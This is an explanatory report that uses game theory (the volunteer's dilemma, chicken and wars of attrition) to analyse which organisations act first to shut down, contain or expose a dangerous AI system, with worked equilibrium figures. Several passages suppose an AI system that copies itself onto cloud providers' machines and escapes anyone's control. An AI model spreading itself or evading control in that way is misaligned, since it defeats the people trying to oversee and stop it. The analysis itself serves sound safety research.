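# The Volunteer's Dilemma in Acting First Against a Dangerous AI System

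## What the dilemma is and who faces it

The volunteer's dilemma is a game in which one player's sacrifice is enough to benefit everyone, and each player would rather someone else made it. Suppose an AI system is doing serious damage and five organisations can each cut it off: the company that built it, the cloud provider whose machines it runs on, the firm that carries its network traffic, the electricity supplier, and a government agency that can order it offline. If it acted, the developer would lose customers, any of the three suppliers would face lawsuits for breach of contract, and the agency would have to defend its order in court. Action by any one of them would keep all five safe, but if they all wait, the damage will reach them all.

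Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this case with a few quantities. The players are the organisations able to act, and n is their number, here 5. Each player either acts or waits. Acting costs a player c. If nobody acts, each player loses L. The ratio a = c/L is the cost of acting as a share of the loss it prevents. If cutting the system off costs 20 million dollars and leaving it running would cost each organisation 100 million, then a = 0.2. The cost c must be between zero and L, so that a player who knew nobody else would act would choose to act.

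The standard version, set out in *Conceptualizing 'Cooperation' and 'Defection' in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Raub, 2022), has two more rules. First, if several players act, each bears the full c, and the extra acts improve nothing. Second, the players choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choices. The second rule is less realistic, because real organisations can watch each other and postpone the decision. The game then becomes a war of attrition, in which delay hurts everyone until one player gives in and acts.

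### Two players: the game of chicken

If the developer and the cloud provider are the only players, a small table can show the whole game. Each cell lists the developer's result first and the provider's second.

| | Provider acts | Provider waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer acts | −c, −c | −c, 0 |
| Developer waits | 0, −c | −L, −L |

With the figures above, in millions, the developer does better by waiting if the provider acts (0 against −20) and by acting if the provider waits (−20 against −100). The same is true with the roles reversed, so each wants to do the opposite of the other. A player who waits while the other acts is free riding, that is, enjoying a benefit that someone else paid for.

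With two organisations, the dilemma resembles chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both lose most if neither does. In the usual story, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. An introduction from Stanford University gives a driver 3 for driving on while the other swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. The games differ slightly, because a driver who swerves does better if the other swerves too, whereas an organisation that cuts off the AI system loses c whether or not the other also does. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, still treats them as equivalent, and in both games each side has the same reason to let the other go first.

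Game theorists predict what players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the two-player game, the two cells in which exactly one player acts are pure equilibria, meaning that each player does one thing for certain. The other two cells are not equilibria, because if both players wait, either would gain by acting, and if both act, either would gain by waiting. With n players there are n pure equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, and none of them involves duplicated effort. But it is hard for the players to agree on one, because each prefers the equilibria in which someone else volunteers, and the rules of the game don't single anyone out. Archetti observes that such an outcome works only if the players settle in advance who will act and when.

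There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which players act with some probability instead of for certain. Say the provider waits with probability q. Waiting then costs the developer 100q on average, while acting costs 20 for sure. The two are equal when q = 0.2, which is a. If both players wait with probability 0.2, neither can do better by changing. (No board of directors needs to toss a coin for this to make sense. The probability can stand for how unsure each organisation is about what the other will do.)

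Exactly one organisation acts only 32% of the time. Both act 64% of the time, which wastes one of the two payments. In the remaining 4%, both wait and the damage goes ahead, although either could have prevented it for a fifth of its own loss. Each organisation's average cost is 20 million, the same as if it had acted for certain, so neither gains anything by hoping to free ride.

### Games that look similar

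People who write about AI and game theory more often use the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, holding back is the best choice whatever the other player does, yet both players end up worse off than if neither had held back. The volunteer's dilemma has no such dominant choice. A player who is sure that the others won't act has a selfish reason to act, which makes the problem easier in one way, because nobody has to persuade the volunteer that acting is worthwhile.

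The prisoner's dilemma applies to decisions about whether to create a danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the think tank RAND, applies it to the race between states or companies to build very capable AI. Even there, whether it fits depends on the size of the benefits and risks. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) considers two parties that can each press a button to set off AI systems that design their own successors. Pressing brings the presser a benefit of 1 and brings both parties an expected damage of r. At r = 3/4, pressing leaves a party better off by 1/4 whatever the other does, but if both press, each ends at −1/2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2, pressing leaves a party worse off whatever the other does. But if two such processes are no more dangerous than one, there are two equilibria at r = 3/2, neither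 pressing and both pressing, because a party that expects the other to press may as well take the benefit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best for each side if it trusts the other to cooperate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, reaches a similar result with different assumptions. In its model, if losing control of the AI would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control passes 10%.

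Stopping a danger that already exists can also become more like a prisoner's dilemma, because L counts only the player's own loss. If cutting the system off in the opening case still cost 20 million but the damage to each organisation were only 10 million, each would do best to wait whatever the others did. Yet a single closure would cost 20 million and save the five organisations 50 million in total. Which dilemma they face therefore depends largely on how much of the harm would fall on the organisations able to prevent it.

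Other tasks need several volunteers. *Coopshift* (2026), which tests language models on games of this family, calls the volunteer's dilemma a "threshold-one public-good dilemma", meaning that one volunteer is enough. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) analyses a general version in which the group needs at least k volunteers, and those who step forward make a sacrifice even if too few others join them. Their sacrifice is also wasted if the group already has enough volunteers without them. Archetti found that a group of 20 players was most likely to fail when k was intermediate. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models cooperation on AI safety and ethics in this way, with a critical number of cooperators below which everyone risks the bad outcome. Examples include a pause in development that works only if all the leading companies join,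 and a system that has copied itself onto the machines of four cloud providers, all of which must now disconnect it. The volunteer's dilemma applies at an earlier stage, while one act is still enough.

### Where the idea came from

Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in March 1964, and two weeks later the New York Times reported that 38 of her neighbours had watched for more than half an hour without calling the police. Commentators blamed apathy and city life. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) suggested that the number of witnesses might be the explanation. They argued that a lone witness bears all the pressure to help, while a crowd shares both that pressure and the blame for doing nothing. A witness who cannot see what the others are doing can also assume that somebody has already called. They used the term diffusion of responsibility for the fall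 in each actor's readiness to act as the number of others who could act instead rises. To test for it, they staged a seizure over an intercom. Students who believed that only they could hear it reported it more often and sooner than those who believed others could hear it too.

Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, went back to the trial records and found no evidence for the 38 eyewitnesses in the newspaper story. The prosecution called five witnesses from the flats overlooking the street. Three of them had seen Genovese with her attacker, and none reported seeing the stabbing. One man's shout drove the attacker off. The second and fatal attack took place in a stairwell that the trial witnesses could not see into. Some residents claimed long afterwards that they or their families had phoned the police. Manning and colleagues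 add that none of this undermines the experiments, which other researchers have repeated many times.

In the corrected story, one witness looked out, saw two people standing close together, and went back to bed. She had not recognised an emergency, so she was not leaving it to her neighbours to act. The volunteer's dilemma assumes that every player knows the danger is real. An engineer who sees an odd pattern in a system's logs may be more like that witness than like the players in the table.

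The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled the bystander's problem formally. Archetti retells it as a story about a group of prisoners who each face ten years in jail unless at least one confesses. If that happens, whoever confesses serves one year and the rest go free. In the letters used above, c is 1, L is 10 and a is 0.1. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that even without apathy, shame or confusion, players who understand the stakes perfectly and care only about their own results sometimes hold back because someone else might volunteer. He found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only for a version in which the players can talk freely beforehand, not for the basic game. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), later experiments support the prediction that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but mostly do not find that larger groups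 fail more often.

### Who can act against an AI system

No published model appears to apply this game to stopping a dangerous AI system, so the application here is original to this report, though there is plenty of related work. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) review research on AI as a collective action problem. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) treats safety as something that benefits every country, whichever one provides it.

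The nearest application comes from AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, which used the economist Scott Barrett's classification of goods. Barrett separates goods that depend on a "single best effort", such as deflecting an asteroid, from those that depend on mutual restraint or on the weakest participant. AI Impacts classified the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent AI as single best effort, and restraint in using such an AI as mutual restraint. Barrett is fairly hopeful about asteroids, since at least one country will probably have both the means to deflect one and enough interest in doing so. That reasoning is sound when exactly one country fits the description, but when several do, they face a volunteer's dilemma because each has a reason to leave the job to the others.

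A first action is the first step that any actor takes, at some loss to itself, to shut down, contain or expose a dangerous AI system. Shutting the system down means ending its operation. Containing it means cutting it off from the computers, networks or power it needs to run. Exposing it means telling people who did not know about it. Five kinds of actor can take at least one of these steps.

| Actor | Shut down | Contain | Expose |
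|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Takes the system offline | Withdraws its network access and tools | Publishes its own findings |
| Cloud provider | Seldom able to end every copy | Suspends the machines the system runs on | Alerts the authorities or other providers |
| Government | Orders the developer to stop | Orders suppliers to disconnect it | Issues a public warning |
| Victim | Can ask a court for an order | Blocks it from the victim's own network | Reports the attack |
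| Employee | Seldom has the authority | Seldom has the authority | Tells the board, a regulator or the press |

Some of these steps fit the game better than others. A victim that blocks the system from its own network protects only itself and needs no encouragement to do so. Reporting the attack is the volunteer's act, because it helps everyone else. An employee's warning about an AI system, unlike a closure, stops nothing until someone with control over the machines responds. This differs from Archetti's main example, in which an animal that spots a predator gives an alarm call, and the call alone spoils the ambush. The employee's sacrifice in giving the warning may simply create a second volunteer's dilemma among the people who hear it.

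The game may also stop applying after a loss of control, when an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. After that point, c may exceed L for every actor, or no single act may be enough.

The developer is the obvious candidate to go first, and some people think it should act before there is an emergency. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges a leading company to close voluntarily and argues that fear of investor lawsuits is not a serious excuse for staying open. In the terms of the game, this is a claim that c, the cost of acting, is small compared with L, the loss if nobody acts.

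Real actors differ in both quantities, which should help. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) imagines three bystanders at a lake where someone is drowning. Only one of the bystanders can swim. The mixed equilibrium implies, absurdly, that the swimmer is the least likely to jump in. Diekmann thought it far more realistic that everyone would expect the swimmer, who has the lowest cost, to act, and that the swimmer would know this. With a dangerous AI system, it is harder to identify the equivalent of the swimmer. The electricity supplier may have the lowest cost, but the developer understands the system best and the agency has the clearest authority, so each of the five can name another that ought to go first.

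## Why each actor does less as more are able to act

When only the developer and the cloud provider can cut off the AI system, each waits 20% of the time and the damage occurs 4% of the time. When all five organisations can cut it off, the damage occurs 13.4% of the time. A few lines of algebra show why adding three organisations that can stop the system makes the damage more likely.

### The equilibrium for any number of players

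Suppose all n players have the same c and L, and each waits with probability q. The probability that the other n − 1 players all wait is q^(n−1), so a player who waits loses L × q^(n−1) on average, while one who acts always loses c.

In a mixed equilibrium, acting and waiting must cost the same. If acting were cheaper, everyone would act for certain, and then any one of them would do better to wait. If waiting were cheaper, everyone would wait, and then any one of them would do better to act. So:

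L × q^(n−1) = c

Dividing both sides by L and taking the root gives the chance that each player waits:

q = a^(1/(n−1))

Nobody acts if all n players wait, which has probability q^n:

chance that nobody acts = a^(n/(n−1))

*Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) gives equivalent formulas, but replaces the loss that everyone suffers if nobody acts with a benefit that everyone gains if somebody does. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* points out that either description can be used. Adding L to every outcome turns the loss into a benefit without changing the difference between acting and waiting.

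With a = 0.2, the formulas give these results:

| Players able to act (n) | Chance that each acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 55.3% | 1.7 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 33.1% | 1.7 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 1.6 | 16.7% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 19.7% |

In the equation, the chance that all of a player's colleagues wait is a, here 20%, for every n. If ten players each acted 80% of the time, as players in a pair do, the chance that a given player's nine colleagues all waited would be about one in two million, too small to justify paying 20 million dollars to guard against it. So each player acts less often, until the chance is 20% again. The damage goes ahead if the others all wait and this player waits too, which has probability a × q. As n grows, q approaches 1, so the chance of failure rises towards a without reaching it.

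As the group grows, each player becomes less likely to volunteer, so the average number of volunteers hardly changes. But the chance that nobody volunteers rises. With an average of 1.6 volunteers, for example, nobody volunteers more often when a hundred players each have a 1.6% chance of acting than when two players each have an 80% chance. Archetti found that larger groups fail more often even when their members are close relatives, who have a stake in each other's survival.

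### Why extra actors bring no gain

Each organisation's average cost stays at 20 million, as in the two-player game, even if a hundred organisations can act. If only one organisation could act, it would also pay 20 million, but it would always act.

Five organisations together lose 100 million on average. About 33 million of this is the cost of acting, since more than one sometimes acts, and 67 million is damage. If exactly one of them always acted, the total would be only 20 million.

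A player gains nothing by mixing, so a rational player might not mix at all. Weesie and Franzen report that under the game theorist John Harsanyi's solution concept, players simply volunteer. Volunteering protects each player from the worst outcome and gives the same average payoff as mixing. But everyone volunteering is not an equilibrium here, just as it is not in the two-player game.

In 1985 Diekmann considered another way out, called superrationality, in which players who reason alike each choose the strategy that would be best if all of them adopted it. The five organisations would each act 55% of the time, which would reduce the chance of failure to 1.8% and the average cost to each to 12.8 million. With a hundred organisations the chance of failure would be only 0.2%, so a larger group would be safer. This arrangement isn't stable either. If four organisations act 55% of the time,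 there is only a 4% chance that all four wait, so waiting costs the fifth 4 million on average, while acting costs it 20 million.

### When each actor stands to lose everything

In the model, the chance of failure never exceeds a, which is fairly reassuring when the threat is a catastrophe. Suppose each of the five organisations is worth 20 billion dollars, would lose all of that in the catastrophe, and could prevent it for 20 million. Then a = 0.001, each organisation acts 82% of the time, and all five wait only 0.018% of the time. Even with a million organisations, the chance of failure would stay below 0.1%. Free riding alone is therefore a poor reason to expect inaction when every actor accepts that the danger would be fatal to itself.

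The chance that nobody acts rises when actors estimate a low loss or a high cost. L is the loss a player expects, so doubt about the danger shrinks it. If the managers of all five organisations think there is only a 1% chance that the system is dangerous, their expected loss is 1% of 20 billion, and a rises from 0.001 to 0.1. The chance that nobody acts becomes 5.6%, about 300 times what it was. L is also capped, because a company can't lose more than it owns, however great the harm to everyone else. A developer whose only product is the dangerous system may think that shutting it down would destroy the company. That puts a close to 1, and at a = 1 the developer has no selfish reason to act even if it is sure that nobody else will.

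Actors who don't take the danger seriously do further harm if the others think they might act. Suppose three of the five organisations dismiss the warnings and will never act, while the other two still have a = 0.001 and believe that all five might act. Each of the two waits 17.8% of the time, as it would in a real group of five, so both wait 3.2% of the time. If they knew that only the two of them might act, both would wait one time in a million.

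### Attempts that can fail

The analysis so far assumes that one act is certain to work, but a real attempt to cut off an AI system might fail. The provider may suspend the wrong machines, or a court may lift the agency's order the next day. No published model appears to cover exactly this case, so the derivation here is original and deserves less trust than the established results.

Let each attempt succeed with probability s, independently of the others, and let it cost c whether or not it succeeds. Write x for the chance that a given player does not stop the danger, either because it waits or because its attempt fails. Waiting then costs L × x^(n−1) on average. Acting costs c plus the loss that remains if this player's attempt fails and nobody else stops the danger, which is (1 − s) × L × x^(n−1). Setting the two equal gives x^(n−1) = a/s, so:

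chance that the danger goes ahead = (a/s)^(n/(n−1))

This is the earlier formula with a/s in place of a. With a = 0.2, s = 0.5 and n = 5, the chance that nobody succeeds is about 32%, compared with 13.4% when every attempt works. Each player tries more often, 41% of the time instead of 33%, because they can rely less on the others, but this doesn't make up for the attempts that fail.

The formula holds when a is less than s and at least s × (1 − s)^(n−1). If a is greater than s, an attempt does the actor more harm than good on average, so nobody makes one. If a is below the lower limit, every actor makes an attempt, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − s)^n.

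Because of that lower limit, adding actors can make failure less likely, up to a point. With a = 0.2 and s = 0.5, a lone actor fails half the time. A second actor cuts the chance of failure to 25%, because both are certain to try. From the third actor on, free riding outweighs the benefit of extra attempts, and the chance of failure rises to 25.3% with three actors and 36.1% with ten, approaching 40% as the group grows. When a is only 0.001, each additional actor up to the tenth roughly halves the chance of failure, to a minimum of about 0.1%. A fairly large group is therefore worth having when the stakes are high and attempts are unreliable.

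*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* contains the closest published model, in which success is a matter of degree and the standard volunteer's dilemma is a special case. In that model, too, extra players can raise or lower the chance of success.

Assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently is optimistic, because five attempts may all fail for the same reason. For example, the system may have already copied itself to a computer that none of the five players controls. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every attempt would work and a 50% chance that none would. In the equilibrium for a = 0.2 and five players, each player tries 20% of the time and the damage goes ahead 66% of the time.

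### Actors with different costs

The developer, the supplier and the agency won't really face the same cost or the same loss. Give each player i its own ratio a_i and its own chance of waiting, q_i. By the same reasoning as before, a player is indifferent between acting and waiting when the chance that all the others wait equals its own ratio. Write Q for the chance that nobody acts. The chance that everyone except player i waits is Q/q_i, and setting this equal to a_i gives:

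q_i = Q/a_i

Multiplying all n conditions together gives Q^(n−1) = a_1 × a_2 × … × a_n, from which Q follows.

If three organisations have ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, the product is 0.009 and its square root is 0.095, so there is a 9.5% chance that nobody acts. The organisation with a ratio of 0.1 acts only 5% of the time, while the two that lose three times as much by acting each act 68% of the time.

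This generalises the absurd result in Diekmann's story of the swimmer at the lake. It arises because a player's ratio determines how likely the others must be to act for that player to be indifferent between acting and waiting. The player with the lowest ratio is indifferent only if the others are very likely to act, so in equilibrium they are. If all three ratios were 0.3, each organisation would act 45% of the time. Now suppose a new law protects the cloud provider from lawsuits and lowers its ratio to 0.1. In the mixed equilibrium, the provider almost stops acting, and the other two organisations, which the law did not help, act more often.

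Diekmann supported his objection to this result with a second example, a cartel in which one firm undercuts the agreed price and any other firm can punish it. In the mixed equilibrium, the firm that can punish most cheaply is the least likely to do so.

Another reason for doubt is that the equilibrium exists only while Q is smaller than every player's ratio. Otherwise, some player would have to wait with a probability above 1. In the example, Q is 0.095 and the smallest ratio is 0.1, so the condition is only just met. If the smallest ratio fell below 0.09, there would be no equilibrium in which all three organisations mix.

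Diekmann took his alternative from the economist Thomas Schelling. In it, everyone leaves the job to the actor who would give up the least by doing it. Schelling argued that people who can't communicate often coordinate on a focal point, an outcome that stands out so clearly that each expects the others to expect it. When the actors are identical, nothing singles one of them out, so a focal point of this kind requires that some would give up less than others by acting.

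A formal theory of how to choose between equilibria, by Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, leads to the same outcome. It relies on risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer to play when the players are unsure of each other. Say organisations A and B would each lose 100 million if neither acted, and acting would cost A 10 million and B 30 million. In the equilibrium where A acts, A would lose 90 million by departing from the plan, and B would lose 30 million. In the equilibrium where B acts, B would lose 70 million by departing, and A would lose 10 million. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium with the larger product of these losses, which is 2,700 for the first and 700 for the second, so A should act. Diekmann described this as a "strength of weakness", because actors with high costs benefit from being poor candidates.

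In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) go further and argue that, at least in theory, the volunteer's dilemma is solved when some actors lose more by acting than others. The strongest actor, the one with the largest net gain from acting, acts alone however many others there are. Vogt and Weesie (2004) describe success in such a group as depending on its strongest link. On this view, an extra actor does no harm, and a more varied group is more likely to include someone who loses little by acting.

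Evolutionary models, in which strategies that do better than average become more common over time, give this view only partial support. *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma* (He, Wang and Li, 2014) studies one strong player among several equally weak ones and finds that Diekmann's mixed equilibrium is unstable, so a small disturbance is enough to end it. Two other outcomes can be stable, and the starting point determines which one the players reach. In the first, the strong player acts alone. In the second, the strong player always waits and the weak players each act with some probability. With ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, the two organisations with the higher ratios each act 70% of the time in this second outcome, and the chance of failure is 9%. *An Evolutionary Analysis of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2006) models players who revise their choices imperfectly and likewise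 concludes that the long-run volunteer need not be the one with the lowest cost.

The focal point also depends on everyone knowing who has the lowest cost of acting. An organisation may have a fair idea of its own legal exposure but very little idea of anyone else's. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, analyse players whose costs differ and who each know only their own. They find that the average player always does better in a larger group, even though the chance of success may rise or fall with size. As the group grows, each player ends up about as well off as a lone actor with the lowest possible cost. The result that extra actors bring no gain therefore applies when costs are identical and known, which is probably not true for AI companies and governments.

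### Sharing the cost

Weesie and Franzen changed the rule that each volunteer pays the full cost, c. In their version, everyone who acts splits c equally. For example, two organisations that cut off the AI system might share the legal bill.

They proved that each player then acts more often than in the standard game and that the group fails less often. Larger groups still fail more often than smaller ones, and the chance of failure doesn't fall to zero. With a = 0.2, five players fail 4.4% of the time under their equation, a third of the rate in the standard game. The average cost to each player falls from 20 million to 8.2 million, so mixing now beats acting for certain.

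The volunteers could draw lots to decide who pays the whole bill instead of dividing it. The average cost is the same, so the choice matters only to players who care about risk. Weesie and Franzen note that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. They predicted that dividing the cost would work better for producing something good, that a lottery would work better for preventing something bad, and that prevention would be harder. Stopping a dangerous AI system is a case of prevention. The five organisations would do even better to agree beforehand on a lottery among all of them, because then somebody always acts and each pays 4 million on average.

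In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025) assume that each volunteer's cost falls much faster than this, shrinking exponentially as others join. With a = 0.2 and L at 100 million, the cost is 20 million for a lone volunteer, 4 million each for two and 0.8 million each for three. The table compares the chance that nobody acts under the three rules.

| Players able to act (n) | Each volunteer pays in full | Volunteers split the cost | Cost shrinks exponentially |
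|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 2.8% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 4.4% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 5.7% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 19.7% | 6.9% | 0.04% |

In the last column, groups eventually become safer as n grows. Each player still acts less often, but the additional players more than make up for it. Amir and colleagues show that this happens only if the cost of acting is low enough. When the cost is high, larger groups fail more often, as in the standard game.

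They also find that the mixed equilibrium can be better for the group than having a single volunteer, which is impossible in the standard game. This is because two volunteers together pay 8 million, less than one would pay alone. That strong assumption suits retaliation or public blame, which are hard to inflict on many organisations at once. It doesn't suit the revenue a developer loses by withdrawing a product, which doesn't shrink when a cloud provider also acts.

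### When one volunteer is not enough

If the danger stops only when at least k players act, one player's action matters only when exactly k − 1 others act. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) analyzes the case where k is greater than 1 and the players are identical. "Nobody acts" is now always an equilibrium, because a lone volunteer would incur c without stopping the danger. There may also be equilibria in which the players act with some probability, and the paper concentrates on the best of these.

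Even in the best equilibrium, adding players while the number who must act, k, stays fixed makes each player less likely to act and the group less likely to succeed. It also leaves each player worse off, whereas in the standard game the average cost stays the same. Suppose a = 0.2 and two organisations must act. The chance of failure is 3.5% in a group of three, 13.1% in a group of five and 20.7% in a group of ten. The average cost to each organisation rises from about 21 million in the group of three to 26 million in the group of ten.

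When more volunteers are required, the chance of success can drop abruptly to zero as the group grows. With the same a and six volunteers required, Nöldeke and Peña calculate that groups of up to 22 have some chance of success. In a group of 23, the only equilibrium in which all players behave alike is the one where nobody acts.

The result is different if the number of players who must act grows with the group. In *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024) consider tasks that succeed as long as no more than a fixed number of players hold back. Shutting down an AI system that has spread to every cloud provider, and survives if two or more of them leave it running, would be such a task. If acting requires a small enough sacrifice, there is a stable outcome in which each player becomes more likely to act as the group grows, and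 in very large groups nearly everyone does. But a larger group must start closer to full cooperation to reach that outcome, so from most starting points a large group ends up with everybody holding back.

### Actors who expect the worst

*Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) proposes that laboratory groups fail less often than the standard formula implies because some people are ambiguity averse, meaning they are reluctant to rely on odds they don't know. In the paper's model, some players assume that whatever they do, the others will respond in the way that is worst for them. These players expect to lose L by waiting and c by acting, so they always act. The rest still decide by average outcomes, and they free ride more because they know that cautious players exist.

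With a = 0.1 and a cautious share of 20%, Guha finds that a group of five never fails, whereas it fails 5.6% of the time in the standard game. But a group can do worse than in the standard game if the others overestimate the cautious share. When the true share is 10% and they believe it is 20%, a group of six fails 40% of the time instead of 6.3%.

Guha assumes that exactly one player in five is cautious, so a group of five always contains one and the failure rate is zero. If each player instead has a 20% chance of being cautious, about a third of such groups will contain none. The other players then act less often, by just enough to cancel the benefit, and the chance of failure in a group of five stays at 5.6%. Cautious players lower the chance of failure only once the group is so large that the others have stopped acting altogether. With these figures that happens at twelve players, where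 the chance of failure is 6.9% instead of the standard 8.1%. At thirty players it is 0.1%.

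## How long everyone waits and who gives in first

In a war of attrition, each player can wait to see whether someone else acts first. If the developer has not taken the AI system offline by Monday evening, the cloud provider can decide on Tuesday whether to act or wait another day. The biologist John Maynard Smith first analysed this game in 1974, for two animals contesting one resource. Shapira and Eshel (2000) extended it in *On the Volunteer Dilemma I* to groups in which one volunteer is enough. They borrow Richard Dawkins's example of hungry penguins at the water's edge, each waiting for another to dive in and reveal whether there is a seal.

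### A fixed loss every day

Suppose the system costs each of n organisations d per day until one of them pays c to stop it. The organisations all have the same c and d and behave alike, and money lost next month counts the same as money lost today.

An organisation can act now for c or wait a little longer. Waiting costs d per day, but one of the others may act in the meantime, which would save the organisation c. Let λ be the rate at which each organisation acts, so that a rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance per day. The other n − 1 organisations act at a combined rate of (n − 1)λ. In a mixed equilibrium the gain from waiting must equal the loss:

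(n − 1) × λ × c = d

Each organisation therefore acts at the rate d/((n − 1)c), and the whole group at n times that. The average wait for an event with a constant rate is one divided by the rate, so:

expected delay = (n − 1)c/(nd)

If acting costs an organisation 10 million dollars (c) and the damage costs it 1 million a day (d), two organisations wait 5 days on average before one of them acts, and ten wait 9 days. The average never exceeds 10 days, however many organisations there are, because 10 days of damage cost an organisation as much as acting would. A single organisation would act at once because it has nobody to wait for.

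These are averages, and some waits are much longer. With ten organisations, there is about a one in nine chance that all of them would still be waiting after 20 days. Having already waited doesn't change anyone's calculation, because earlier losses can't be recovered.

Each organisation's average cost is c, the same as when everyone chose once. In the group of ten, an organisation loses an average of 9 million to the delay and has a one-in-ten chance of paying the 10 million to act. The group loses 100 million on average, but would have lost only 10 million if one organisation had acted immediately.

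### A daily risk of disaster

An AI system might do no damage until it does something irreversible. The model can represent this by replacing the daily loss with a constant daily risk, s, of a disaster that causes each organisation a loss of L and ends the game.

An organisation that waits risks losing L when it could have paid c, which would leave it worse off by L − c. As before, it may also save c because somebody else acts. The two balance when:

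(n − 1) × λ × c = s × (L − c)

A volunteer and the disaster are now in a race. The group acts at the rate nλ and the disaster arrives at the rate s, so the disaster comes first with probability s/(s + nλ). Putting in the value of λ from the equation above makes s cancel out:

chance that disaster comes first = (n − 1)c/(nL − c)

In terms of a, the probability that the disaster comes first is (n − 1)a/(n − a). This formula is original to this reference, but two checks support it. First, Shapira and Eshel proved that in their model, where a volunteer risks its life with probability D, each player acts at the rate s(1 − D)/((n − 1)D). Replacing D with a gives the rate used here. Second, with two organisations, c at 20 million and L at 100 million, each organisation's average cost equals the 20 million it would pay by acting at once. The disaster comes first 11.1% of the time, which costs each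 organisation 11.1 million on average. In the other 88.9% of cases, each is equally likely to be the one that pays 20 million, which adds the remaining 8.9 million.

The table compares this with the one-shot game, again with a = 0.2.

| Players able to act (n) | Disaster if everyone chooses once | Disaster if everyone can wait and watch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 16.7% |
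| 10 | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| 100 | 19.7% | 19.8% |

The disaster is more likely when organisations can watch each other, for every n above 1 and every a below 1. They never duplicate effort, because the first act ends the game. But each still loses c on average, so the more frequent disasters offset what they save by avoiding duplication.

The size of the daily risk doesn't change the chance that the disaster happens before anyone acts, because a more dangerous system makes everyone act sooner, in exact proportion. With five organisations and a = 0.2, each one acts at the same rate as the disaster arrives. The game lasts about 17 days on average if the daily risk is 1%, and less than two days if it is 10%. In both cases, the disaster comes first one time in six.

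This result depends on the organisations knowing the risk and being able to act quickly. If the same five believe the risk is 1% a day when it is really 10%, they act at the rate that suits a 1% risk, and the disaster comes first two times out of three. If suspending the machines takes three days, the chance of disaster in that time is 3% for a system with a daily risk of 1% and 26% for one with a daily risk of 10%. Fast-moving dangers are therefore worse in practice than the formula implies.

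Shapira and Eshel stress a different result, that each player's chance of survival is the same in a group of any size. This is compatible with the table because in a larger group each player is less likely to die as a volunteer and more likely to die in the catastrophe, and the two changes cancel out. They also found that the result holds if the players die one at a time, because those who remain adjust how readily they volunteer.

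### When the danger or the cost changes

A system may become more dangerous as it gains capabilities or access. Shapira and Eshel allow for this and find that players volunteer more readily as the danger grows. If everyone knows how the risk will change and c stays the same, the organisations' rate of acting stays in proportion to the risk, so the chance that disaster comes first is the same as when the risk is constant.

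A change in the cost of acting has a bigger effect. In their model, each player volunteers at the rate:

(s × (1 − a) + daily change in a)/((n − 1)a)

If c is falling fast enough to make the top line negative, nobody acts. With a daily risk of 1%, L at 100 million and c at 20 million, this happens when c is falling by more than 0.8 million a day. It might fall that fast while government lawyers draft an order to protect the cloud provider from lawsuits, since each day of drafting reduces the provider's legal exposure. Even a sole actor would wait. Waiting would serve its own interests, but the disaster may harm others who gain nothing from the cheaper lawsuit.

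A rising shutdown cost has the opposite effect. If hospitals and banks come to rely on the system, switching it off becomes more expensive every week. In the same example, each organisation acts twice as fast if the cost rises by 0.8 million a day.

The danger may also fade while everyone holds back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, which progresses at its own steady speed. A pause lets safety research catch up. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk the firms may either race or hold back together, and at high risk holding back is the only equilibrium. The size of the risk matters here, unlike in the volunteer's waiting game, because the firms weigh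 it against profits that grow as they develop AI.

### Costs that only their owners know

In *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) analysed waiting when players have different costs of acting and each knows only its own. A player with a low cost has less to gain from holding out, so it waits less time, and the player with the lowest cost acts first. The group gets the right volunteer without anyone having to disclose a cost, but only after a delay.

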